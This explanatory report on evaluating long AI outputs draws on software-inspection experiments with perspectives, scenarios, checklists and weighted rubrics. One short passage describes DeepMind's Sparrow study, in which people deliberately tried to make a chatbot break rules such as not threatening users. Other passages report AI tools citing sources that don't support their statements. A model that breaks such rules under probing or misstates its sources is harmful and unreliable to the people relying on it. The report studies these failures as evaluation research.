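The main weakness of the experiment is that everybody used the normal method first and a perspective second. Basili and colleagues chose this order because people who had just learned a perspective might have gone on using it when told to read normally. But by Wednesday the developers had practised on two documents, so they might have done better with any method. A group that used the normal method on both days would have shown how much developers improved through practice, but the experiment had no such group, partly because developers' time was expensive and partly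 because the volunteers were supposed to receive training in return.

Fatigue may also have contributed to the gains. On Monday the developers read the NASA document in the morning and the generic one in the afternoon, and on Wednesday they reversed the order. They were therefore tired when they read a generic document with the normal method and fresh when they read one with a perspective. The gains were larger for the generic documents, and Basili and colleagues consider a fatigue effect plausible.

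Other features of the experiment could have hidden part of the benefit. In the second run, the researchers assigned perspectives at random, so a designer might have had to read as a tester. Some developers also didn't stick to the method, including one of the more experienced ones, who admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do."

### Better readers or different readers

Assigning perspectives could help a team by leading each person to find more defects or by leading people to find different ones. The NASA figures suggest that the first effect was larger.

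In the second run, the average developer found 24.6% of the defects in a generic document with the normal method and 32.1% with a perspective. At these rates, three independent readers would together find about 57% of the defects with the normal method and 69% with perspectives. That is a difference of 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for the actual teams. Most of the teams' advantage is therefore what one would expect from each reader finding more defects, whatever their perspectives.

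A smaller part may come from reduced overlap. All the teams found less than independent readers would have, because their members' lists overlapped. In each of the four comparisons, this shortfall was one to three points smaller for the perspective teams. That fits the theory, but the estimate is rough because it treats all readers and all documents of a type as equal. In the second run, the designers found 11 defects in the cash-machine document, and readers with other perspectives also found nine of them.

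The reason individuals improved is uncertain. Writing test cases may force people to read closely, or the training or Monday's practice may have helped. None of these explanations requires team members to have different perspectives, so three people who all read as testers might have done just as well.

### Whether the perspectives find different defects

*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested whether readers assigned the perspectives of designer, tester and user find different things. The readers were 30 fourth-year engineering students at Lund University in Sweden, ten for each perspective. Each student read either the cash-machine or the parking document from the NASA experiment. Because every student had a perspective, the study could not show whether perspectives are better than ordinary reading.

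The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of defects they found, the number they found per hour, or which defects they found. In each document, the students found 24 defects in total, ten of which were found by readers from all three perspectives. Defects that one group found often were mostly found often by the other groups too.

Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, Regnell and colleagues simulated inspections in which each perspective was better at finding one third of the defects. They concluded that 30 readers were enough to reveal fairly small differences, and that the test worked reliably when the chance of finding a defect differed by more than 30 percentage points. However, the experiment was less sensitive than the simulation, because only five readers per perspective read each document, while the simulation had ten per perspective for one document.

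Even so, specialists as sharply divided as those in the example, who find 60% in their own class and 10% in the others, would probably have shown up. A weaker division might not have, but it would also matter less, because readers who find 50% in their own class and 20% in the others add only about two percentage points to what a team of generalists finds.

Regnell and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment from Kaiserslautern in Germany, with two runs of 25 and 26 students. Readers assigned a perspective found significantly more defects than readers without guidance, both individually and in simulated teams. However, readers with different perspectives did not differ significantly in how well they detected five classes of defects. As at NASA, readers with a perspective did better, but there was little sign that this was because they found different defects from one another.

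### Comparisons with checklists

Many companies already give their inspectors a checklist, so a fair comparison should include one. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) reports three studies with a total of 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. The developers inspected code in teams of two. With the perspective method, one member of each team read as a tester and the other as a code analyst, who works out what the code does and compares it with the specification.

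Each developer used both methods on different code. Half started with the checklist and half with a perspective, so practice could not systematically favour either method. Laitenberger and colleagues counted the defects that the two members of each team had found before meeting. They also confirmed from the drafts perspective readers handed in that these readers had followed the instructions.

| Study | Minutes per reader, checklist | Minutes per reader, perspective | Lead of the perspective teams | p |
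|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 115 | 146 | about 13 points | 0.007 |
| Second | 119 | 133 | about 9 points | 0.10 |
| Third | 168 | 151 | about 15 points | 0.02 |

The leads in the table are calculated from the effect sizes and standard deviations that Laitenberger and colleagues report. When the three studies are combined, a result this strong would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.00002). Perspective teams also spent less time per defect, in reading and in the meeting afterwards. Developers said they understood the code better after reading it from a perspective, which may be why they needed less time to explain their findings to each other.

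These are the strongest results in favour of assigning perspectives, because the readers were professionals, the comparison was with a checklist and the order varied. But no team consisted of two testers or two code analysts, so the advantage may have come from the tasks themselves rather than from combining different perspectives.

*Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) reports less encouraging results from two repetitions of the NASA experiment with students at two Brazilian universities. Each repetition had 18 undergraduates, used only the generic documents, and replaced the normal method with a checklist. Simulated perspective teams had no significant advantage in either repetition (p = 0.33 and 0.14). Everyone used the checklist first, so any benefit from practice should have helped the perspectives.

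The parking document shows how unstable the results were. In each repetition, nine students read it using a checklist and nine read it from assigned perspectives. In the first, the checklist readers together found 20 of its 32 defects and the perspective readers found 14. In the second, at the other university, these totals were reversed.

In the first repetition, the average student found about 15% of the defects in this document with either method. The gap between 20 and 14 therefore came almost entirely from the greater overlap among the lists of readers with different perspectives. Fabbri and colleagues also found that some defects turned up from only one perspective, which they take as a sign that the perspectives complement each other. But with three readers per perspective, each finding so few defects, that would often happen by chance.

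Checklists did better than assigned perspectives in an experiment at Osaka University. In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues had 59 third-year students inspect design diagrams with 15 planted defects in December 2001. Of these students, 21 used a checklist of 20 questions, and 38 read as a user, a designer or an implementer. Individual students found about the same share of defects, 70% with the checklist and 69% with a perspective. But when the researchers combined students into simulated teams of three, groups of checklist teams did better than groups of perspective teams in 98% of the comparisons for one software system and in nearly all of them for the other.

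The billions of comparisons all reuse the same 59 people. A more important limitation is that the students did not all read the same material. Those with a checklist received every diagram, while those with a perspective received only the diagrams relevant to their role. Among the students with a perspective, only users received the activity diagrams, which contained four of the defects, and only implementers received the component diagrams, which contained three.

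The 69% for perspective readers therefore seems to refer only to defects in the diagrams they received. These readers spent 51 minutes on average and about ten minutes per defect, so each found around five defects, while checklist readers each found about ten. If each reader finds 70% of the defects in a diagram, three independent readers together find 97%. A perspective team had only one reader for seven of the 15 defects, so its disadvantage would be much the same even if the perspectives had no effect.

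An earlier experiment with 18 people had the opposite result for the same kind of diagram. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues report that its perspective teams were 41% more effective than checklist teams.

### Why the results differ

| Place | Readers | Perspectives compared with | Order of methods | Result for perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 26 developers | Normal method | Normal method first | Better in the second run, weaker in the pilot |
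| Bosch | 60 developers | Checklist | Half started with each | Better |
| Brazil | 36 students | Checklist | Checklist first | No significant difference |
| Osaka | 59 students | Checklist | One method per student | Worse, but with less material per reader |
| Lund | 30 students | Other perspectives | One perspective per student | No significant difference between them |

The results from Lund and NASA are compatible. NASA compared perspective readers with people who used their normal method, while Lund compared perspective readers with one another. The two results could both occur if a perspective makes people read more carefully but doesn't make them find very different defects.

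The results probably also depend on what perspectives are compared with. Regnell and colleagues list three experiments that compared them with unguided reading (in which they include NASA's normal method), and all three favoured perspectives. Comparisons with checklists have had mixed results. A checklist already gives readers some guidance, so a perspective may add less.

Both studies with professionals favoured perspectives, but so did the student experiment in Kaiserslautern and another with 66 students at the University of Maryland, so the readers' profession doesn't explain the pattern on its own. In Maryland, readers with little or moderate experience benefited significantly, but highly experienced ones did not. This fits with the experienced NASA developer who went back to old habits. A less experienced colleague said a perspective helped because it focused the questions and ended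 the confusion of "trying to wear all the hats".

Checking whether people follow the method may also make a difference. At Bosch, the drafts showed that they had. More detailed instructions do not necessarily help, however. In a Norwegian experiment with 48 students, also summarized by Regnell and colleagues, readers given fuller instructions for reading from a perspective took significantly longer than those given the original instructions, reported fewer possible defects and did not find a larger share of the real ones.

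Several studies were too small to be conclusive. The reversal in Brazil shows that with nine readers per method, the gap can be six defects in either direction. A result of "no significant difference" from so few people is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

### Expertise, aspects and points of view

Evaluators of AI outputs can vary who the raters are, what quality they judge, or whose needs they consider. All three could be called assigning roles, but they have different effects.

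Choosing raters for their expertise, as OpenAI did for GDPval, means they know the field but not that they bring different perspectives. The three experts who graded a legal memorandum were all lawyers with the same instructions. They could all have checked the cited cases closely and skipped the damages calculation, which an accountant would have checked first.

In the software experiments, experience in a role hardly mattered. Basili and colleagues found only weak correlations between the years a developer had spent as a designer, tester or user and the share of defects they found from that perspective. Fabbri and colleagues saw no clear relationship either, although most of their students had little experience of any kind. It would be risky to conclude that anyone can play any role, because a perspective can direct a rater's attention to what they already know but can't replace missing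 knowledge. A developer knows enough about testing to read as a tester, but a lawyer who reads a clinical summary as a pharmacist won't recognise an excessive dose.

An evaluator can also give each rater one quality to judge, such as accuracy, completeness or clarity. One reason is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's ratings of others. For example, a rater who admires a report's style may rate its accuracy more generously. Assigning accuracy to a separate rater may not prevent this, because that rater still sees the style. The physicians in CQA-EVAL may have shown the halo effect when rating the models' longer answers, but each of them rated every quality, so the study could not show whether separate raters would have avoided it.

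Splitting the qualities among raters is inefficient for long outputs because each rater has to read the whole text. Three people who each rate one quality of a 40-page report at ten pages an hour spend 12 hours and produce one rating per quality. If all three rate every quality, the reading time is the same and each quality gets three ratings, which the evaluator can average and compare. Answering fewer questions saves little time compared with the reading. So for ratings, the split is worthwhile only if the halo effect is quite strong.

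When the goal is to find defects, a rater who reads only for missing warnings, which the physicians in CQA-EVAL found hard to judge, has a reason to keep asking what should be there. But if each rater looks for only one category of defect, some defects may not be assigned to anyone. For example, a report can be accurate, complete and clear but answer a different question from the one the client asked.

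Giving each rater a point of view is closest to what the software inspectors did. Suppose a hospital asks a model for a 40-page report on whether to buy a new scanner. The table shows how three raters might approach the report.

| Reader | What this person has to do with the report | A defect that may stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Approve or refuse the purchase | The savings assume more patients than the hospital treats |
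| Radiologist | Use the scanner every day | The report compares image quality for the wrong examinations |
| Building engineer | Install it | Nothing is said about the weight of the machine |

The three jobs require different information, so the readers' lists may overlap less than those of a designer, a tester and a user reading the same software requirements. This is a guess, and the Lund result is a reason to check it. Perspectives that seem different may lead people to the same defects, particularly when an error is obvious or when the assigned perspective is only a sentence at the top of the instructions.

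Evaluators can also choose perspectives based on the defects they expect. Basili and colleagues suggest looking at which kinds of errors are common in a project. If omissions are common and the user's perspective is good at exposing them, a team could assign that perspective to more than one reviewer. An evaluator whose model often cites sources that don't support its claims could assign two raters to the citations and one to everything else. This requires records of past defects, including those that were found only after an evaluation.

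The Osaka experiment suggests that raters with a narrow perspective should still receive the complete output. The building engineer may be the only rater who knows enough to notice a mistake in the technical chapter, but an engineer who reads only that chapter can't notice that the budget leaves out the reinforced floor. Giving each expert one chapter of a long report saves time, but it reduces the number of people who could catch each defect.

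The same reasoning applies when the reviewers are models. The two instances of Claude that reviewed the new version of Bun received the same instruction. Two instances of one model may share weaknesses, so the second may find less than an independent reviewer would. Giving one the persona of a security specialist and the other that of a maintainer helps only if it changes which defects they find. A persona can change the tone and vocabulary of a review while leaving the list of defects almost unchanged, so an evaluator would have to run the pair with and without personas on code with known defects and count the distinct defects found each way.

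### A comparison at equal cost

Reading from an assigned perspective often takes longer. In the first Bosch study, perspective readers took 26% longer than checklist readers, but in the third they took 10% less time. In Osaka, perspective readers spent ten minutes per defect, while checklist readers spent six. In Maryland, perspective readers found more defects in total than unguided readers but fewer per hour.

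Extra time can cancel the gain from specialisation. If each specialist takes a third longer than a generalist, three specialists use as many hours as four generalists. In the example with three classes of defects, four generalists find 76%, compared with 68% for the three specialists. A team with assigned perspectives therefore has to outperform generalists working the same total hours, not just the same number of generalists.

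The experiments above all used software documents, and neither GDPval nor CQA-EVAL compared different assignments. To test whether assigning perspectives helps with long AI outputs, an experimenter could randomly assign raters to teams of three under the conditions below. Each team would have the same total hours to evaluate the same reports, which would contain known defects.

| Instructions | Comparison that shows the effect |
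|---|---|
| All three raters look for any defects | The baseline |
| All three read from the same perspective and do the task that goes with it | Against the baseline: the effect of having a perspective and a task |
| Each reads from a different perspective and does its task | Against the same-perspective teams: the effect of having different perspectives |

The teams whose members share a perspective are essential. The NASA and Bosch experiments lacked them, so they could not show whether any gain came from people reading more closely or from teammates reading differently from one another. Each perspective should appear equally often among these teams. Otherwise the comparison might only show that testers, for example, are better raters than users.

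Such an experiment would have to be large. If raters are expected to find 66% of defects in one condition and 71% in the other, an experimenter needs about 1,350 defects per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 45 reports with 30 known defects each. If the reports have 40 pages and each rater spends four hours on one, the reading takes 540 hours per condition. The real figure would be higher, because the same raters read all the defects in a report, so the results for those defects are not independent. Detecting an effect as large as the 14 points at NASA would require far fewer reports.

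## Scenarios that give each rater a task to perform

A rater told to read as a tester still has to work out what a tester would do with the document. A scenario specifies this, and an evaluator can use it with or without a perspective. In Basili and colleagues' scenarios, testers wrote test cases, designers drew up a high-level design, and users wrote a user's manual. Each reader also answered questions based on what they had produced.

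Suppose the requirements for a cash machine include the sentence "The machine must refuse any withdrawal above the daily limit."

| Kind of instruction | Wording | What the reader does with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Read as a tester | Decides what a tester might object to |
| Checklist | Can every requirement be tested? | Answers yes or no |
| Scenario | Write a test for every requirement | Chooses an amount to withdraw and writes down what the machine should do |

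The sentence sounds testable, so a reader with the checklist may well answer yes. A reader with the scenario has to choose an amount for a test case, and discovers that the document never gives the limit. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, similarly criticise checklists for asking general questions without giving readers a concrete method for answering them. The moderator can also look at a test case afterwards to see what the reader did, which a "yes" doesn't show.

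### The tester's procedure

The tester goes through the document one requirement at a time. For each, they write one or more tests that would show whether the finished program meets it, using their normal approach to testing. Basili and colleagues supply five questions to answer along the way. Applied to the daily limit, they might work like this:

1. Is there enough information to identify what to test and what counts as passing? The test needs an amount just above the limit, so the tester can't write it if the limit is missing.
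2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result? If page 12 allows customers to withdraw everything in their account, the same withdrawal has to fail under one requirement and succeed under the other.
3. Will the test give the correct value in the correct units? The limit may be in euros while the bank's computer reports withdrawals in cents.
4. Could a programmer interpret the requirement differently, and would that affect the test? "Daily" could mean a calendar day or the past 24 hours. A customer who reaches the limit at 11 p.m. and returns at 1 a.m. gets more money under one interpretation but not under the other.
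5. Does the requirement make sense, given the general description and what the tester knows about such machines? A limit of €50 is useless if the machine dispenses only €100 notes.

The tester is more likely than an ordinary reader to notice contradictions between distant pages, because the test for page 3 is already in the tester's notes when they write a nearly identical one for page 12.

The procedure can also miss a requirement that the author forgot, because the reader only writes tests for requirements in the document. Someone drafting the user's manual is more likely to notice that nothing explains what happens when the machine keeps a card. Basili and colleagues intended organisations to adapt both what the reader builds and the questions to suit the document and the organisation's past problems.

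### Experiments with defect-based scenarios

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an influential test of scenarios in 1995. Each scenario targeted a class of defects instead of representing a future user of the document, an approach called defect-based reading. The three scenarios covered inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions. A reader with the data-type scenario, for example, checked whether each data object in the document was specified consistently.

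The readers were 48 graduate students in computer science, who worked in teams of three. They inspected the requirements for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known defects) and for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known defects). The experimenters used only defects that were already in the documents or that they had introduced by accident while adapting them. Most of the text was in a formal notation based on tables.

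All readers received a list of defect types. Unguided readers had no other help, while checklist readers also had detailed questions taken from industrial checklists. Each member of a scenario team followed a different one of the three scenarios. Everyone had up to two hours to read a document alone before the team met. Porter and Votta later repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table shows the average share of known defects that the teams found.

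| Readers and document | Unguided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Developers, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Developers, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams had higher detection rates than the other teams in every row. With results pooled across both documents and the two other methods, students had a detection rate of 51% with scenarios and 35% without, while developers had 38% with scenarios and 21% without. The students' rate was 16 percentage points higher with scenarios, a relative increase of 46%. Basili and colleagues reported an improvement of about 35%, perhaps because they averaged the results differently.

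The developers' results come from only six teams, and three of those teams produced all four scenario results. Teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them, because Porter and Votta feared that the method would influence how people read afterwards. As a result, 11 of the 15 scenario inspections by students and developers took place in the second round, when the teams had already practised on another document. Practice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since detection rates did not differ significantly between the rounds. Part of the gain may also have come from dividing the work, because, as at NASA and Bosch, no team had all its members follow the same scenario.

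### Defects outside the assigned class

As Regnell and colleagues summarise the 1995 experiment, scenario readers found significantly more of the defects their scenario targeted than readers using the other methods, and found other defects at about the same rate. The narrow task therefore did not make them overlook everything else, as it could have.

This matters because the specialists' lead over generalists depends on what they notice outside their own class. Suppose each of three specialists finds 60% of the defects in one class and still finds 30% in the other two. The team then finds

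1 − 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.80

or 80%, compared with 66% for the three generalists in the earlier example. That gain applies only to defects that belong to somebody's class. Porter and Votta estimated that their three scenarios addressed about half of the defects covered by the checklist, and more than half of all the defects fell outside the scenarios. If half of the defects belong to nobody's class and each reader finds 30% of those, the team's total falls to about 73%.

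### Mixed results in later experiments

Other researchers repeated the comparison with the same two documents. All the experiments in the table except the one at Lucent took place at universities.

| Place | Readers | Scenarios compared with | Result for scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 | Unguided reading and checklist | Better |
| Bari, 1997 | 30 | Unguided reading and checklist | No significant difference |
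| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 | Checklist | Better on one of two documents |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 | Checklist | No significant difference |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18 | Unguided reading and checklist | Better |

The Strathclyde experiment, by James Miller, Murray Wood and Marc Roper, had slightly more participants than the original. Its scenario readers found significantly more defects than its checklist readers in the cruise-control document but not in the water-level document. In the Bari experiment, scenario readers weren't significantly better even at finding the defects their scenarios targeted.

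A 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes confirmed that the size of the effect differed between the five experiments. According to Regnell and colleagues, Hayes suggested that Maryland and Lucent stood out because their readers knew the notation better and because cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. The second explanation doesn't fit the Strathclyde result well, because scenarios helped readers in Scotland with the cruise control but not with the water-level system.

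The notation is a more plausible explanation, though the data can't confirm it. A procedure for checking data types does little to help someone who struggles to read the tables that contain them. Similarly, a rater who has never used a cash-flow statement might gain little from instructions to recalculate one in an AI output.

### Three scenarios for one research report

The scenarios below are untested illustrations in which a city asks a model for a 40-page report on whether to replace its 30 diesel buses with electric ones. In the first, the rater traces ten of the report's claims to their sources.

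> Choose the ten cited claims that matter most to the recommendation. Open each source and copy the passage that comes closest to supporting the claim. Mark each claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not found. If a claim is partly supported, describe how it differs from the source.

The rater hands in a table of ten claims, each with a passage and a verdict, which another person can check in a few minutes. The table can expose invented references, misquoted figures and exaggeration. For example, the report may state that the batteries last 12 years when the source gives eight years as guaranteed and 12 as possible. Tracing can't expose an error in the source itself, a false claim without a citation, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from true claims. It also leaves the remaining citations unchecked.

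A different rater could recalculate one table:

> Find the page where the report gives each input to the table of costs and savings. Recalculate every figure in the table in a spreadsheet. List the figures you can't reproduce and the inputs you can't find.

This rater hands in the spreadsheet and the two lists. Suppose page 9 says that each bus saves €18,000 a year in fuel and lasts 12 years. The total for 30 buses is then €6.48 million, but the table gives €8.1 million, so the model must have assumed a 15-year life. Recalculation can expose errors like this, mixed-up units and unstated assumptions. It won't show that the €18,000 is wrong or that the model left a cost out of the table, because the rater's spreadsheet will repeat those mistakes.

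The last rater uses the report to make the decision it is meant to support:

> You are head of the city's transport department. Using only the report, write one page that approves, refuses or postpones the purchase, with the amount, the date and any conditions. Cite the report page that supports each statement. Whenever you need information that isn't in the report, write down what is missing before you continue.

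The rater produces a one-page decision and a list of gaps in the report. To set a date, for example, the rater needs to know how long it takes to connect the depot to the power grid, and may find that the report doesn't mention the connection. The task can also expose contradictory recommendations, or a report that compares two types of electric bus without answering whether to buy any. It is poor at catching plausible false statements, because the rater bases the decision on them. Sensible raters may also reach different decisions from a good report, so an evaluator looking for defects should examine the list of gaps rather than whether the raters agree on the purchase.

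The three tasks partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The rater who recalculates and the rater who makes the decision would both miss a wrong fuel saving of €18,000, but the rater who traces sources would probably catch it if it was among the ten claims. All three would miss a false statement in an uncited paragraph if it didn't affect the table or the decision.

### Probing for one rule violation

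DeepMind gave people a task of this kind to test Sparrow, an experimental chatbot. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese, Trębacz and colleagues, 2022) divides good behaviour into 23 rules, one of which is not to make threats. Participants received one rule at a time and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. Sparrow did so in 8% of cases.

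In this task, as in a defect-based scenario, each person looks for one class of failure and produces something, in this case a conversation. The 8% comes from deliberate attempts to make Sparrow break a rule, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would break one in ordinary use.

Raters can't probe a finished report in the same way, because its text is fixed, but they can probe the model by varying the request. To test whether it invents sources, a rater might ask for a report on a subject with almost no literature and then look up every reference. Each attempt produces another long document, so the rater may need an hour to find out whether it worked, whereas a participant who fails to provoke a chatbot can try again within a minute.

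### Tracing citations in AI answers and reports

Source tracing is now an established way of evaluating AI tools that cite their sources, although models often do most of the tracing. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their system split the answers into statements and compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported. Doctors who independently assessed some of the material largely confirmed the results.

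The share of fully supported answers depends heavily on answer length. If each statement independently has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements is fully supported 90% of the time, but a report with 100 statements only 13% of the time. The share of supported statements is easier to interpret for long outputs because its expected value is 98% in both cases.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) examined search tools and deep-research tools, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies, so the percentages may not apply to current tools.

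DeepTRACE also found that deep-research tools gave one-sided answers to debated questions. A rater who only traced citations would miss this, because every citation in a report can be correct even if the report omits all the evidence for the other side. A rater doing the decision task is more likely to notice the omission, provided they know there is another side.

### Judging an output by using it

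Code is the easiest kind of output to judge by using it, because a computer can run it. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR then reviewed the passing code as a proposed contribution to each project, and none of it was ready to merge without changes. Typical problems were inadequate tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

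Running the code and deciding whether to merge it are both ways of using it, but they exposed different defects. A program can work correctly and still be hard for the next developer to change. An evaluator therefore has to choose a task that resembles what the client will do with the output. METR's percentages are a poor guide to current systems because they come from only 18 tasks and a model from early 2025, but the difference between the two tests is still informative.

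Defects can also show up in use long after a review, as when developers revert a merged change. These can include problems that no rater thought to look for, but they are found too late to help the people who first relied on the code.

GDPval came close to this approach for reports and other professional documents, but its raters didn't have to act on the deliverables they ranked. A lawyer who has to file a memorandum that afternoon may notice a missing deadline that a lawyer comparing two memoranda would overlook. An evaluator could test this by giving two lawyers the same flawed memorandum and asking only one to prepare the filing.

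### What the tasks cost

Tracing ten claims to their sources takes an hour and 40 minutes at ten minutes per source. Recalculating a table with 30 figures takes an hour and a half if each figure needs three minutes. Making the decision requires reading the whole report, which takes four hours at ten pages an hour, plus perhaps an hour for writing. Together, the three tasks take a little over eight hours, about the same total time as two people each reading the report once without a task.

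Someone also has to write the scenarios, and Porter and Votta strongly suspected that organisations would have to develop and adapt them for their own environment. The bus scenarios could be reused for other purchasing reports with few changes, but not for a clinical summary. Writing scenarios is easier to justify for an evaluator who receives fifty similar reports than for a client who receives one.

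Scenarios don't always need more reading time. All readers in the Maryland and Lucent experiments had the same two-hour limit, so scenario readers could not have benefited from extra time. The tasks for the bus report are harder to fit into a fixed time because the rater has to open outside sources or write a document that someone else can use.

A more serious risk is that raters complete the procedure and stop reading. The students at Maryland still found defects outside their assigned class, but their procedures required them to read much of a short document. A rater who traces ten claims can fill in the table perfectly after reading only the paragraphs around those claims. If page 31 recommends a bus that is too tall for the city's main tunnel, that rater may never see the page. Paying raters per completed task would make this worse.

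Evaluators can reduce the risk by having every rater read the whole output before starting the task and by providing a separate form for other defects. For the bus report, this adds four hours each for the rater who traces sources and the one who recalculates the table. The total rises to about 16 hours, which is enough time for four people to read the report without a task. A fair trial would therefore compare three scenario raters with four ordinary readers. Some of the known defects should be in parts of the report that no scenario covers, such as the paragraph about the tall bus.

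## Rubrics that score several aspects of an output

A rubric lists what a report should and should not contain, whereas a scenario sets out what a rater does with the report. Each rubric item has a point value, so the verdicts on separate items add up to a score. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays. AI developers now use them to compare and, increasingly, train models.

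### General and task-specific rubrics

With a general rubric, raters score every output on the same aspects, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The physicians in CQA-EVAL in effect used one, since they rated every answer for correctness, relevance and communication of risks. A task-specific rubric lists what an answer to one particular request must and must not contain. For the report on the city's buses, a rater would use a general rubric to score how complete the report is, and a task-specific rubric to check whether it says how long it takes to connect the depot to the power grid.

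An evaluator can write a general rubric once and reuse it, but raters then have to think of omissions themselves, as the physicians did with missing warnings. A question-specific criterion, such as "warns against taking the drug with alcohol", gives raters a specific omission to check for, but the evaluator has to write new criteria for each question.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Han, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. Analytic rubrics score several dimensions separately, while atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. General rubrics tend to be analytic, and task-specific rubrics tend to be atomic.

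HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, combines general and task-specific criteria. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's rubrics to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries on Google's results pages. Of the 41,180 criteria involved, 85% were specific to one conversation.

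### Drafting, review and weights

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with rubrics for evaluating deep-research tools. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, has 101 requests on subjects from business planning to history. Three people worked on each request. The first drafted the request and its criteria, the second returned drafts with comments until both were satisfied, and the third independently reviewed the result and made final changes.

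In one example, for a request for a report on social media, the draft criterion was whether the answer "talked about different stuff like politics". The final criterion requires the report to identify at least five areas of society and gives examples. A grader can check this much more easily, but the minimum of five is somewhat arbitrary, since a report with one thin paragraph on each of five areas meets it and a report that covers four areas thoroughly does not.

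The rubrics contain 2,593 criteria and took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request. This effort makes sense when an evaluator wants to compare many models on the same requests, because the evaluator can reuse each rubric for every new report.

Sharma and colleagues use the word "expert" loosely. Their experts had a strong background in science or engineering and were good at designing tasks. They chose subjects they knew, but were not specialists in the subject of each request. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience.

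PRBench's rules for writing criteria are stricter than most. Each criterion should test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information needed to check it. A criterion such as "names the court and the deadline" would break the first rule, because a grader can't tell how to score a memorandum that names only the court. The criteria should not overlap, so that an answer doesn't lose points twice for one mistake, and together they should cover everything in a perfect response.

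To set a weight, the expert first chooses one of six levels of importance and then a number within it.

| Level | Weight if desirable | Weight if undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 to 10 | −8 to −10 |
| Substantial | 4 to 7 | −4 to −7 |
| Slight | 1 to 3 | −1 to −3 |

One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. After a second expert had reviewed each rubric and software had checked its form, independent experts judged whether each criterion was valid and marked 93.9% of them as valid. This is good evidence that the listed criteria belong in the rubrics, but the experts judged only the criteria they were given, so the figure doesn't measure how many important ones were missing.

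### Calculating a score

The usual score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a short rubric for the bus report has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to buy the buses and gives reasons | 10 | Yes |
| States the total cost over the buses' lifetime | 5 | Yes |
| States how long the power connection takes | 5 | No |
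| Recommends a bus too tall for the city's main tunnel | −8 | Yes |

For a negative criterion, "met" means that the report has the fault. The score is

(10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 7/20 = 0.35

Without the fault, the report would score 0.75. A report that met only the negative criterion would score −0.4. HealthBench and PRBench average the scores over all requests and raise a negative average to zero.

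ResearchRubrics uses the same formula but lets graders give half the points for a partly satisfied criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that awards points for each fault an answer avoids and divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With the same verdicts, the bus report would then score 15/28, or 0.54. Scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless the formulas match.

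### Fatal errors in a long rubric

In the short rubric, the wrong bus lowers the report's score by 0.40 because the penalty is 8 of 20 points. A longer rubric might have 20 positive criteria worth five points each and the same penalty for the bus. The last column shows scores with a cap of 0.30 for any report with this fault.

| Report | Positive criteria met | Bus fits the tunnel | Ordinary score | Score with the cap |
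|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | No | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| B | 18 of 20 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without the cap, the report that would lead the city to buy unusable buses ranks first. Even PRBench's heaviest penalty, −10, would only lower its score to match report B's. Any single fault counts for less when a rubric offers more points for other things.

An evaluator can also make a criterion required, so that any report that doesn't meet it fails, whatever its other merits. Sharma and colleagues call criteria "mandatory" if their weight is 4 or 5, positive or negative, but their formula adds them up like any other criteria. They report mandatory and optional failures separately. They note that an overall score of 60% can mean that a report has dangerous gaps or that it is sound but lacks polish.

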